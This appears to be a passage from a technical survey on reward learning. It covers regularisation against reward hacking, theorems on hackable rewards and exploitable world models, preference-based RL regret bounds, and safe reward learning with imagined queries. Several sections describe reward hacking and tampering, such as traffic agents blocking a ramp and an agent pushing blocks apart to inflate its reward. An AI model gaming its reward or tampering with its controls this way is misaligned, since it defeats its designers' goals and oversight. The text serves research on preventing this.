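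If errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in learned reward. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a light tail but no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They note that light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

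*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. In the example above, it is about 1,000 for the first policy and a million for the second, so it penalises the changes that the KL divergence misses. The paper also compares how often the learned and reference policies visit each state-action pair, instead of comparing their action probabilities, because a slight change in steering can take a car somewhere it has never been.

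Their guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose the learned and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the pairs that the reference policy visits, and measure each in standard deviations from its average there. We can split the learned reward into r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an uncorrelated remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy with a chi-squared divergence of X can raise the average remainder by at most √X. Its gain in true reward is therefore at least

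(gain in learned reward − √((1−r²)·X))/r.

With r = 0.8, a gain of 2 in learned reward and X = 6.25, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.5)/0.8, or about 0.63. If r and the learned gain stay the same, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement once X exceeds about 11. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training, penalising changes in the visited states prevented reward hacking while improving on the reference policy.

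### The reward hacking theorem

Besides asking how much value a planner loses, we can ask whether two rewards ever rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they do.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that hackability is almost unavoidable. If a set of policies contains at least one policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities, then two rewards are hackable on that set unless they rank all its policies identically or one of them values all its policies equally. This result applies to the set of all policies, the set of near-optimal policies, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

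The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. Policies with equal value under one reward therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for two rewards cross, some small change in visit counts raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other, so the two rewards rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If the surfaces coincide everywhere, the two rewards rank all policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

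Suppose a ferry also leaves from the fork and is worth 0.75 under the true reward and 0.8 under the learned one. Both rewards rank the bridge first, the ferry second and the road third. A policy that takes the bridge 55 per cent of the time and the road otherwise has a true value of 0.765, which is more than the ferry's, but it is worth less than the ferry under the learned reward. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, but the planner still crosses the bridge and has no regret.

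The theorem is therefore much weaker than a proof that optimisation will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackable rewards need not lead to hacking. They still conclude that people should treat a learned reward as a means of training a policy in a controlled setting, and validate that policy before using it. Laidlaw and colleagues call something reward hacking only if optimisation makes the true reward lower than it is under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses their definition for a method that corrects rewards with human feedback.

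The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. It is then almost always possible to find a different reward that never contradicts the true one, although it may treat some unequal policies as equal. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never contradicts the true reward, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

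### The same problem in the dynamics

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in the same way. Two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. Suppose the learned crossing probability is 0.89 instead of 0.9, and the learner knows the ferry is worth 0.75. A policy that takes the bridge 51 per cent of the time and the road otherwise is worth 0.753, slightly more than the ferry, but in the learned model it is worth 0.748, slightly less than the ferry.

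The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to the same sets of policies as the reward hacking theorem. On any such set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them makes all policies equally good. This holds even when the errors are small or the policies are near-optimal.

A policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof can't reuse the flat surfaces. It uses the fact that in a finite MDP the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. The value under each model therefore has a gradient at every policy, which is the direction in which value rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. If they point the same way throughout even a small region,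 they must do so everywhere, because the values are ratios of polynomials, and the two models then rank all policies identically. The argument applies to any two value functions of this form, so it also proves the reward hacking theorem.

Any model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, because if two transition models rank two policies differently, some reward function also ranks them differently from the true reward. But not all reward hacking can be recast as model exploitation. If rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, two reward functions can still rank the policies differently, but the dynamics have no effect on which policy is better.

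The second difference concerns finite sets of policies. The paper first corrects the result for rewards, which fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line, as they do at the fork with only the road and the bridge. Any reward there either agrees with the true ranking, reverses it or makes the routes equal. Even with this correction, the result has no counterpart for transition models. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step and a third falls in between, whatever the dynamics. No transition model ranks these policies differently, so none can differ from the true ranking without contradicting it. The guarantee fails harmlessly in this example because nothing can be exploited. Nobody has found a general condition for when a finite set is safe.

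### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since some reversal is almost certain, the useful question is how large it can be. The paper calls two models ε-exploitable if each prefers a different policy by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the models differ by at most d in total variation, this can't happen as long as the planning horizon 1/(1−g) is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4·ε/d)]/2.

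For ε = 1 and d = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. The total reward over this horizon is at most 11, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9 per cent of the maximum.

| Tolerance ε | d = 0.01 | d = 0.001 | d = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 steps | 10.6 steps | 32 steps |
| 1 | 11 steps | 33 steps | 101 steps |

Planning about ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

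The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's exact bound in the first section. Let D be the most that the two models' values for any one policy can differ. Suppose one model assigns policy A a value more than ε above policy B's, and the other assigns B a value more than ε above A's. These two gaps add up to more than 2ε. Their sum also equals the difference between the models' values for A plus the difference for B, which is at most 2D, so D must exceed ε. Setting D equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

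One example reaches this limit exactly. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 1 per step. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it with probability d to a state with no reward that it can't leave. The learned model swaps the two actions. With d = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the better action is worth 11 and the worse one 10, so a planner that uses the learned model picks the worse action and loses 1.

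Regret can still exceed ε at the safe horizon. The horizon rules out only cases in which both preferences exceed ε, and a planner will follow the learned model even if it prefers a policy by a tiny margin. Lobel and Parr's bound still limits regret to 2·D, which is 2 at the safe horizon in this example. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using human preferences to repair models that go wrong anyway.

### When the reward and the dynamics are both wrong

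Two errors that are harmless separately can do damage together. If the learner at the fork believes that p is 0.75, it values the bridge at 0.75 and still crosses. If it instead knows p but values A at 0.8, it compares 0.9 with 0.8 and again crosses. With both errors, it compares 0.75 with 0.8, takes the road and loses 0.3.

Errors in the dynamics and reward models can also multiply. Suppose the learned dynamics model gives the road a 1 per cent chance of ending at some place C, where it never actually leads. The reward model has no data about C and assigns it a reward of 100. The learner then values the road at 0.99·0.6 + 0.01·100, or about 1.59, and takes it. The reward at C would not matter if the dynamics were correct, and if that reward were at most 1, the false transition would add no more than 0.004 to the road's value. Limiting learned rewards to a plausible range therefore also helps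 protect against errors in the dynamics.

The two-error guarantee from the first section applies only if the learner can bound the reward and dynamics errors at every state and action. For g = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.01 and a dynamics error of 0.0046 keep the regret below 1, a tenth of the maximum value. If the learner knows only its average errors over 10,000 equally covered state-action pairs, all of the error could be at a single pair. The averages would then have to be below 0.000001 for the reward and 0.0000005 for the dynamics to give the same guarantee. Combining the two results gives a valid proof, but no realistic learner could meet its conditions.

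Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) proved a more practical guarantee in *Deep SPI* by limiting how much the policy can change. In their motivating example, a learned model assigns a reward of 20 to a region where the true rewards are negative. The policy that collected the data almost never went there, so the mistake barely affects the average error. A planner that can choose any policy will pick one that goes straight to the region, but a planner that has to stay close to the old policy can't.

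Their bound uses only the average reward and transition errors on the old policy's data. It also assumes that episodes end and that the learned model changes smoothly between similar states. If no action's probability rises by more than a factor of K, the gap between a policy's real and modelled value is proportional to these errors and to

1/(1/K − g).

For g = 0.9, this factor is 10 if the policy doesn't change, 19 for K = 1.05 and 110 for K = 1.1, and the guarantee disappears at K = 1.11. A traveller who crosses the bridge half the time could therefore raise that share to at most about 55 per cent in one update, and would need new data before the next one. For g = 0.99, the probability of an action could rise by only about 1 per cent of its current value in each update.

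Delgrange and colleagues assume that the agent observes its rewards, so it can measure its average reward error. A learner that infers its reward can't measure that error, so it would need some other reliable limit on it to use the bound.

None of these theorems covers how errors in an inferred reward and a learned transition model interact when the planner can choose any policy. Planning probably favours policies that both models overrate, since those look best. The two errors may also be related and partly cancel out, as in the previous section, where a false belief about p distorted the inferred reward for B. Correcting the transition model without inferring the reward again can therefore lead the planner to a worse policy.

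## Can preferences support the same guarantees?

Comparisons between trajectories can reveal more about a reward than demonstrations do. Under the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, a person prefers a trajectory with total reward R₁ to one with total reward R₂ with probability

σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

At the fork, a learner can infer the rewards from how often people prefer one trip to another. If they prefer a trip to B over a trip to A 59.9 per cent of the time, B is worth log(0.599/0.401), or 0.4, more than A. If they prefer A to the trap 64.6 per cent of the time, A is worth 0.6 more than the trap. These two percentages determine all three rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. Comparisons can therefore separate B from the trap, which demonstrations at p = 0.9 could never do. The learner doesn't need to know p, because people judge trips that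 have already happened.

However, a precise estimate of the difference between B and A takes many answers. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.065, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 42,000. An agent that observed noiseless rewards would need only one visit to each place.

The unknown constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but it can change the agent's behavior if their lengths vary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task that gives a reward of −1 per step and ends when the agent reaches a goal. Changing the reward to +1 per step doesn't affect any comparison between segments of equal length, but it makes the agent avoid the goal for as long as it can.

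### What has to replace observed rewards

The learner needs to know the link function, which turns a difference in total reward into a probability. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* proves that without it, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with only two candidate link functions. At the fork, people prefer B to A 60 per cent of the time, A to the trap 65 per cent and B to the trap 73 per cent. If A were worth 0.95 instead of 0.6, a link function that rises steeply just above zero and again near 1 could produce the same percentages. The road would then be better than the bridge.

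The link function also needs a minimum slope. If someone always picks the better outcome, the learner can tell only that B beats A and A beats the trap, and that ranking would be the same if A were worth 0.95. The learner can measure the size of a difference only because people sometimes choose the worse trip. For the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is about 0.197 at a difference of 1 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10. At a difference of 10, people choose the better trip more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so their answers would hardly change if the difference were 11.

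The true reward must belong to the class of rewards that the learner considers, a condition called realisability. This class must also be simple enough to learn. The usual measure of its complexity is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which no answer is determined by the earlier ones. For a linear reward with d features, this dimension is about d.

### An optimistic algorithm

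*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a model-based algorithm that learns preferences and dynamics together. In each episode, it runs two policies once each and asks a person which trajectory is better. It chooses the policies in four steps.

1. It fits a preference function and a transition model to all earlier episodes by least squares. The preference function gives the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another. For the transitions, the algorithm predicts the average of a test function of the next state. With no known reward to plan for, it picks the test function about which it is most uncertain, as in reward-free exploration.
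2. It builds a confidence set around each fit, containing every function whose predictions for the past data are close enough to the fitted ones. With high probability, the true functions are in these sets.
3. It discards policies that are clearly beaten. A policy stays if, with all the uncertainty counted in its favour, it would win at least half its comparisons against every other policy.
4. From the remaining policies, it runs the pair whose comparison is most uncertain, counting uncertainty about both preferences and dynamics.

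The true probability that a trip over the bridge beats a trip along the road is 0.9·0.599 + 0.1·0.354, or about 0.574. At first the algorithm can't exclude either route, so it compares them. With a margin of two standard errors, it would need about 180 comparisons to rule out the road.

Every policy that survives the third step can lose at most the remaining uncertainty, and the fourth step picks the pair for which that uncertainty is largest. The agent therefore loses much only in episodes that also teach it much. If the uncertainty after k episodes is about 1/√k, its sum over K episodes is about 2√K. Chen and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

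√(D·H·K·log N) + √(D′·K·log N′).

The first term comes from the dynamics and the second from the preferences. D and D′ are eluder dimensions, and N and N′ are the numbers of functions needed to approximate each class. Average regret per episode falls as 1/√K, so a hundred times as many episodes reduce it to a tenth. For linear mixture dynamics and linear preference probabilities, no algorithm can improve the dependence on K or the numbers of features by more than logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √H.

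If the two classes are equally complex, the dynamics term is larger by a factor of √H, so preferences need not be the harder part. They can become the harder part when the link function is flat, because for a link such as Bradley–Terry, D′ contains the squared ratio of the steepest to the shallowest slope. This factor is about 1.6 if total rewards differ by at most 1, but about 30 million if they differ by up to 10. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the linear version avoids this factor by assuming a linear preference model. The paper's own algorithm, which explores at random instead of optimistically, also has sublinear regret, but with an extra factor that grows as the link function gets flatter.

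The algorithm of Chen and colleagues is computationally inefficient. Because people judge whole trajectories, the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the learner would have to search through all policies that take this history into account. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses posterior sampling instead of confidence sets. The learner samples two reward functions, each with a transition model, and plans a policy for each pair. A rater then compares the resulting trajectories. The bound on the final policy's expected loss falls as 1/√K. Starting with a set of recorded comparisons lowers the bound further, and by more if the rater knew the true reward well and answered consistently.

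### Winning comparisons and earning reward

Chen and colleagues define regret as the probability that the best policy beats the chosen one, minus one half, rather than as lost reward. By this measure, the regret of taking the road is 0.074 instead of 0.3.

The best route can also differ between the two measures. Suppose the trap's reward is −20, so that the bridge is worth −1.1 and the road 0.6. A trip to B still beats a trip to A 60 per cent of the time, and a fall into the trap counts as only one lost comparison, however low the reward. The bridge therefore wins about 54 per cent of comparisons. The algorithm would learn to take it, with zero regret by its own measure but a true loss of 1.7 per trip relative to the road.

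An advantage of counting wins is that it doesn't require a reward. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can explain such circular preferences. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* therefore also considers the von Neumann winner, a possibly random policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. Such a policy always exists. If a reward does explain the preferences, the von Neumann winner is guaranteed to maximise it when the dynamics are deterministic. This guarantee doesn't cover the fork, where the dynamics are random.

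### Turning answers into rewards

When preferences come from a reward, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* keeps the guarantee in terms of lost reward. It places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether all reward functions that fit the earlier answers nearly agree on the difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare the two trajectories many times, converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

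The reduction needs a realisable reward class, a known link function with slope at least α, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small reward errors. For finite problems, the last condition is easy to meet, because standard algorithms tolerate errors of order ε/H. The learner then finds an ε-optimal policy in as many episodes as if it observed its rewards. In the simplest version, people compare single state-action pairs, and the number of questions is of order

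H²·S²·A²/(α²·ε²).

In the earlier worked example, with S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 4 million questions. If the reward is linear in three features, the number falls to about 23,000. These figures leave out constants and assume that repeated answers to the same question are independent, which is more plausible when the answers come from many people than from one.

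In principle, the reduction would also handle the trap with a reward of −20 correctly, and the guarantee about lost reward would still hold. But it would require more questions than anyone could answer, because the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the slope, which is about 10⁻⁹ when total rewards differ by 20.6.

Asking only when the answer is uncertain also avoids learning the whole reward function first, which would require exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. The person compares only trajectories that the agent has actually produced, so the agent must visit dangerous places before it can ask about them. Asking about imagined trajectories would remove this need.

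### Planning with three bonuses

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, adapt optimism to robot control, where the confidence sets above would be impractical. Their agent trains several reward models, dynamics models and value functions, and uses the disagreement within each group as a measure of uncertainty. The value functions estimate the reward beyond the planning horizon. At each step, the agent imagines many action sequences and gives each the score

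Σ gᵗ·(reward + λ₁·reward uncertainty + λ₂·dynamics uncertainty) + g^H·(final value + λ₃·value uncertainty),

where the sum runs over the H imagined steps. It takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It also chooses its questions optimistically, favouring pairs of segments with a high predicted preference and high disagreement among the reward models. Once it has used up its budget of questions, it stops planning and follows a policy that it has trained along the way.

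The regret over N episodes is at most of order

H³·√N·(G₁^1.5 + G₂^1.5) + (e₁ + … + e_N).

G₁ and G₂ measure how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics and the reward, and eₙ is the error of the value function in episode n. The regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than N only if the sum of these errors does too. If the value function is off by 0.1 in every episode, the sum is 0.1·N, and average regret need not approach zero. G₁ and G₂ must also grow slowly enough, which they do for very smooth functions but not for all the rougher functions the theory allows.

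The theorem assumes an exact planner, and reward and dynamics models whose uncertainty reliably covers their errors. Assuming this of the reward model removes much of the difficulty of learning from preferences. The proof models the reward with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, and doesn't account for how errors in people's answers become errors in the reward. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the networks they use in practice may not be as well calibrated as the theorem assumes.

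They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. They generated the preferences from the true reward and allowed between 500 and 10,000 questions. The success rate averaged over training was 76 per cent, compared with 61 and 62 per cent for two methods that don't learn the dynamics. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the method.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
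| Full method | 76.1% |
| No reward bonus | 75.5% |
| No value bonus | 74.3% |
| No dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of questions | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

With the other parts in place, the reward bonus added almost nothing on average, although results for single tasks varied a lot between runs. Optimism about the dynamics and a good choice of questions mattered more. When the agent instead subtracted its uncertainty during evaluation, it did worse on all four tasks tested, and its success at opening a drawer fell from 78 to 31 per cent. Nabail and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimates help with exploration but do not reliably measure risk.

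### Correcting a hand-written reward

People can often write down a reward that is roughly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps that reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward, and people compare that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. PBRR then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

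Suppose the bridge holds with probability 0.5, and a designer gives a reward of 1 to any trip that leaves the road and 0.6 to reaching A. The agent crosses, although the road is better by 0.1 on average. When a crossing ends at B, people usually prefer it to the reference trip along the road. The hand-written reward already ranks the two trips this way, so PBRR penalises changes to the reward of either one. When a crossing ends in the trap, people usually prefer the road. The learner could fit this preference by raising the reward for A or lowering the reward for the trap, and a second penalty makes it favour lowering the trap's reward. Both penalties fade over time, so they don't permanently distort the reward if the designer made other kinds of mistakes.

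For a variant of PBRR, regret grows at most as √T over T rounds, provided that total reward is linear in known features and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. This variant switches to the most uncertain pair of policies when a comparison with the reference policy would give too little information. Its regret bound is slightly looser than that of an earlier method that starts without a hand-written reward, so the theory shows no benefit from having one.

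The experiments show the benefit, but they use a simpler version without the switch, so the regret bound doesn't cover them. A separate theorem shows that once the simpler version's policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. That theorem requires noiseless answers based on regret, but the simulated answers in the experiments were noisy and based on total reward.

The test tasks were traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld. Each came with a hand-written reward known to cause reward hacking. In the traffic task, for example, rewarding average speed led automated cars to block a ramp so that other cars couldn't join the motorway. PBRR outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and by the end it matched or outperformed every other method. It was already ahead in three tasks after two corrections. These results are averages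 over only three runs. In the insulin task, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so some exploitable errors remained.

### Do people judge by total reward?

Suppose every step costs 1, and one segment of two steps leads towards the goal while another leads away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people are indifferent. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one. The regret of a segment is the sum of

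V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

over its steps, and people prefer segment 1 to segment 2 with probability σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

The researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid, explained its rewards in dollars and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the chosen answer. Policies trained with the regret model were more often near-optimal when there were few preferences, but both models led to near-optimal policies when there were many. The evidence therefore favours the regret model by a modest margin, but it comes from one deterministic game.

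The difference matters more when outcomes are random. At the fork, crossing the bridge is the right decision even when it ends badly. Someone who judges by regret therefore prefers a fall into the trap to a safe trip to A 57 per cent of the time, and is indifferent between B and the trap. A learner that reads these answers as judgements of total reward concludes that B and the trap are both worth 0.3 more than A. This is the reward that fitted a noisy expert's behaviour but led the learner into the trap when p fell to zero. Reading the answers correctly, as judgements of regret, doesn't help, because the learner can recover only the bridge's lead of 0.3 from them. It also needs the dynamics to interpret them, since regret depends on the values of later states.

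Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based answers identifies the set of optimal policies, even if the answers contain no noise. That guarantee applies to the environment in which people gave the answers, and at the fork it doesn't extend to other values of p. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on how they are asked. Because their game was deterministic, they couldn't test which of the two people judge when luck is involved.

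Some of the bounds for total reward still hold if people judge by regret. If the learner's reward class includes the negative of each action's regret, a policy's expected total under that reward is exactly the negative of its true regret, so planning with it in the same environment is safe. The reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning then still works, with a different slope. The √K bound of Chen and colleagues also holds if their class of preference functions includes regret-based ones.

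The guarantees fail when the learner's model class is too small. In the delivery game, the true reward depends on a few features such as the road surface and coins, but an action's regret depends on where the goal is. A learner restricted to those features can't represent the regret that people are judging, so realisability fails. The √T bound for PBRR fails for the same reason, unless regret is linear in the chosen features. The theorem for UBP2 does not apply if regret-based answers leave its reward models miscalibrated.

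Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how such a mismatch affects regret in general. M people compare each of the agent's trajectories with one from a reference policy. For each person, the difference between the actual and the ideal probability of preferring the agent's trajectory adds up to at most W over K episodes. Regret again counts lost comparisons instead of lost reward, and no algorithm can guarantee that it grows more slowly than the larger of √(K/M) and W. Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit by giving less weight to episodes with high uncertainty. A learner that treats the answers as unbiased can have a regret of order W·√K, up to the maximum of K.

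If people at the fork judge by regret but the learner expects them to judge by total reward, the average difference is about 0.044 per comparison of a crossing with a trip along the road. W grows in proportion to K and reaches about 44 after 1,000 episodes. This happens to do no harm at the fork, because people prefer the bridge in about 57 per cent of comparisons either way. In the worst case, however, average regret never approaches zero. Asking a hundred people instead of one would reduce √(K/M) from about 32 to 3, but W would stay at 44 if they all judged by regret.

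## Can a reward be learned without entering dangerous states?

Most of the regret bounds so far apply to an agent that starts afresh in every episode. Suppose instead that the agent has a single life. It returns to the fork after each visit to A or B, but falling into the trap ends all further reward. An agent that always crosses then earns at most 9 in total on average, however many rounds are available, because one crossing in ten is fatal. Taking the road earns 0.6 every time. If the agent knows these numbers, its best plan over 1,000 rounds is to take the road until four rounds are left and then cross, which earns about 601 on average. With a fresh start in each round, it could cross every time and earn 900 on average.

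*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per round and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, their effects are swapped. The agent can't tell the environments apart before it acts, so any first move, even a random one, risks trapping it in the zero-reward state in at least one of them. No learning algorithm can prevent regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds in that environment.

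Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps or by dividing the agent's interaction into episodes. Some reset the agent after each episode. Others compare it only with the best it could still do after its earlier mistakes, so an agent that falls into a trap in the first episode has no regret in later ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

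Avoiding dangerous states is harder when the reward is unknown. An agent that knows its reward has to learn only where its actions lead, but one that has to infer its reward may know exactly where the bridge leads and still not know whether ending up in the trap is bad. It cannot learn this from demonstrations at p = 0.9, and it can learn it from comparisons of real trips only after a fall, which is too late if it has a single life.

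### Asking about imagined behaviour

A person can say that falling is bad without seeing a real fall. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

The learner first fits a generative model, which predicts the likely starting states and how each action changes the state. It then uses this model to make up trajectories for a person to judge. Ideally, it would pick the trajectories whose labels would most improve the final agent, but nobody can compute that in realistic problems. ReQueST searches instead for four kinds of trajectory:

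- ones on which several separately trained reward models disagree most;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which expose places that the reward models overrate;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger;
- ones that differ most from everything the person has already labelled.

Each search maximises its own score plus λ times the logarithm of the trajectory's probability under the generative model. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic, and λ = 0 allows almost any trajectory. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label stands for a fixed reward, such as 1, 0 or −10. The learner retrains its reward models and repeats the cycle until the person is satisfied with what the models score highest and lowest. The agent acts in the real environment only after that, by planning in the learned model. At the fork, a single label on an imagined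 fall would distinguish the trap from B.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, who labelled each step according to the true reward. In a navigation task on a square map, the agent started in the lower left corner during training, far from a trap region near the upper right. At test time it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach its goal. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. In two baselines, users labelled only real trajectories from the training environment. Those reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and the agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

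The imagined trajectories also exposed a mistake in the learned reward. The initial demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The search for high predicted rewards therefore led to the far corner, which the user labelled neutral. This corrected the mistake before the agent had acted on it.

This was an easy test of safety because Reddy and colleagues wrote the navigation dynamics by hand instead of learning them, and each query could place the agent anywhere on the map. They call their choice of training and test environments a sanity check, in which queries restricted to reachable states should fail. When they tested the reward in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. ReQueST again beat the baselines in a car racing game, a more demanding test because the learner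 had to model images. Leaving out the queries with low predicted reward hurt its performance most there, because the car rarely left the road unless the search made it do so.

### Where does the model learn about danger?

The generative model can simulate a fall only if it represents what happens in one. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random behaviour and acknowledge that collecting this data may involve visiting unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so this exploration need not be repeated for each one. They suggest safe demonstrations or records of past failures as alternative data.

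The problem remains even if a person labels the trap correctly. If all the recorded crossings ended at B, a model that counts transitions gives a fall a probability of zero. The planner therefore still crosses, even though the learned reward for the trap is very low. A small dataset can easily miss the falls, as the third section showed.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) took up the suggestion of safe demonstrations and replaced the simulated users with people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to avoid danger, and their 15,000 trajectories trained the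 dynamics model. Contractors then watched imagined clips and drew a curve for each, rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. Drawing the 700 curves took only ten hours, compared with 160 for the exploration.

The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard model-free agent given the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on arena size, and contractors' mistakes caused all the falls that remained.

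The researchers then removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model and collected new curves. The new agent was about as safe as the old one. The contractors had drawn negative values whenever the agent came close to the edge, which was enough to keep it away, so the model no longer had to predict a fall.

This works only if there are warning signs before a state becomes dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is no intermediate state between safe and unsafe. The bridge is similar if it looks the same until it breaks. The method also requires people who can explore safely and recognise danger when they see it. Only a few experts could explore safely in a helicopter, and a future AI system might tamper with its controls in ways that no person would notice.

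The other version of the arena tested tampering by letting the distance between two blocks set the reward that the standard agent received. That agent pushed the blocks apart and collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST managed the task, but its reward was only partly learned. The researchers programmed a bonus of 100 for eating an apple, because an agent that maximised the drawn curves would have stood next to one forever. When simple labels replaced both the curves and the bonus, the agent barely managed one apple, because only about ten of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten.

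Neither study proves a bound on regret or on the number of dangerous visits.

### Handing over the decision

The contractors supplied their knowledge of danger before the agent acted, but an agent could also ask for such knowledge when needed. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) studies an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward and cannot start over. In every round, it can act or let an advisor who knows both act instead. If the advisor acts, the agent sees the action and what happened, but never the reward.

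Let t be the planning horizon, roughly 1/(1−g), and let total reward be scaled so that its maximum conceivable value is 1. A world is an environment together with a reward. Kosoy calls a set of worlds learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each t, whose value in each of these worlds approaches the best possible value in that world as t grows. By the theorem, a countable set of worlds is learnable if the advisor is sufficiently rational in each of them, and an agent that plans optimally for a prior over these worlds will learn whichever of them is real.

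The agent constructed in the proof keeps a probability for each world and uses these probabilities to calculate each action's expected loss of value. If some action has an expected loss below t^(−1/3)/β, where β measures the advisor's rationality, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

Delegation is rare because each delegation helps the agent learn which world it is in. The agent delegates only when the worlds it still considers possible differ in which actions are harmful, and those worlds then also differ in what the advisor would do. With finitely many worlds, the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each delegation removes an amount on the order of t^(−2/3), where t is the number of rounds. The uncertainty therefore runs out after about t^(2/3) delegations. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 delegations in a million rounds, or one per cent of decisions.

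A commenter on Kosoy's post explained where the exponent comes from. The agent loses up to t·t^(−1/3)/β = t^(2/3)/β by acting alone for about t rounds. It loses about 1/β each time it delegates, because the advisor isn't perfect, so t^(2/3) delegations also lose t^(2/3)/β. A stricter threshold would reduce the first loss but increase the second. Both shrink to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

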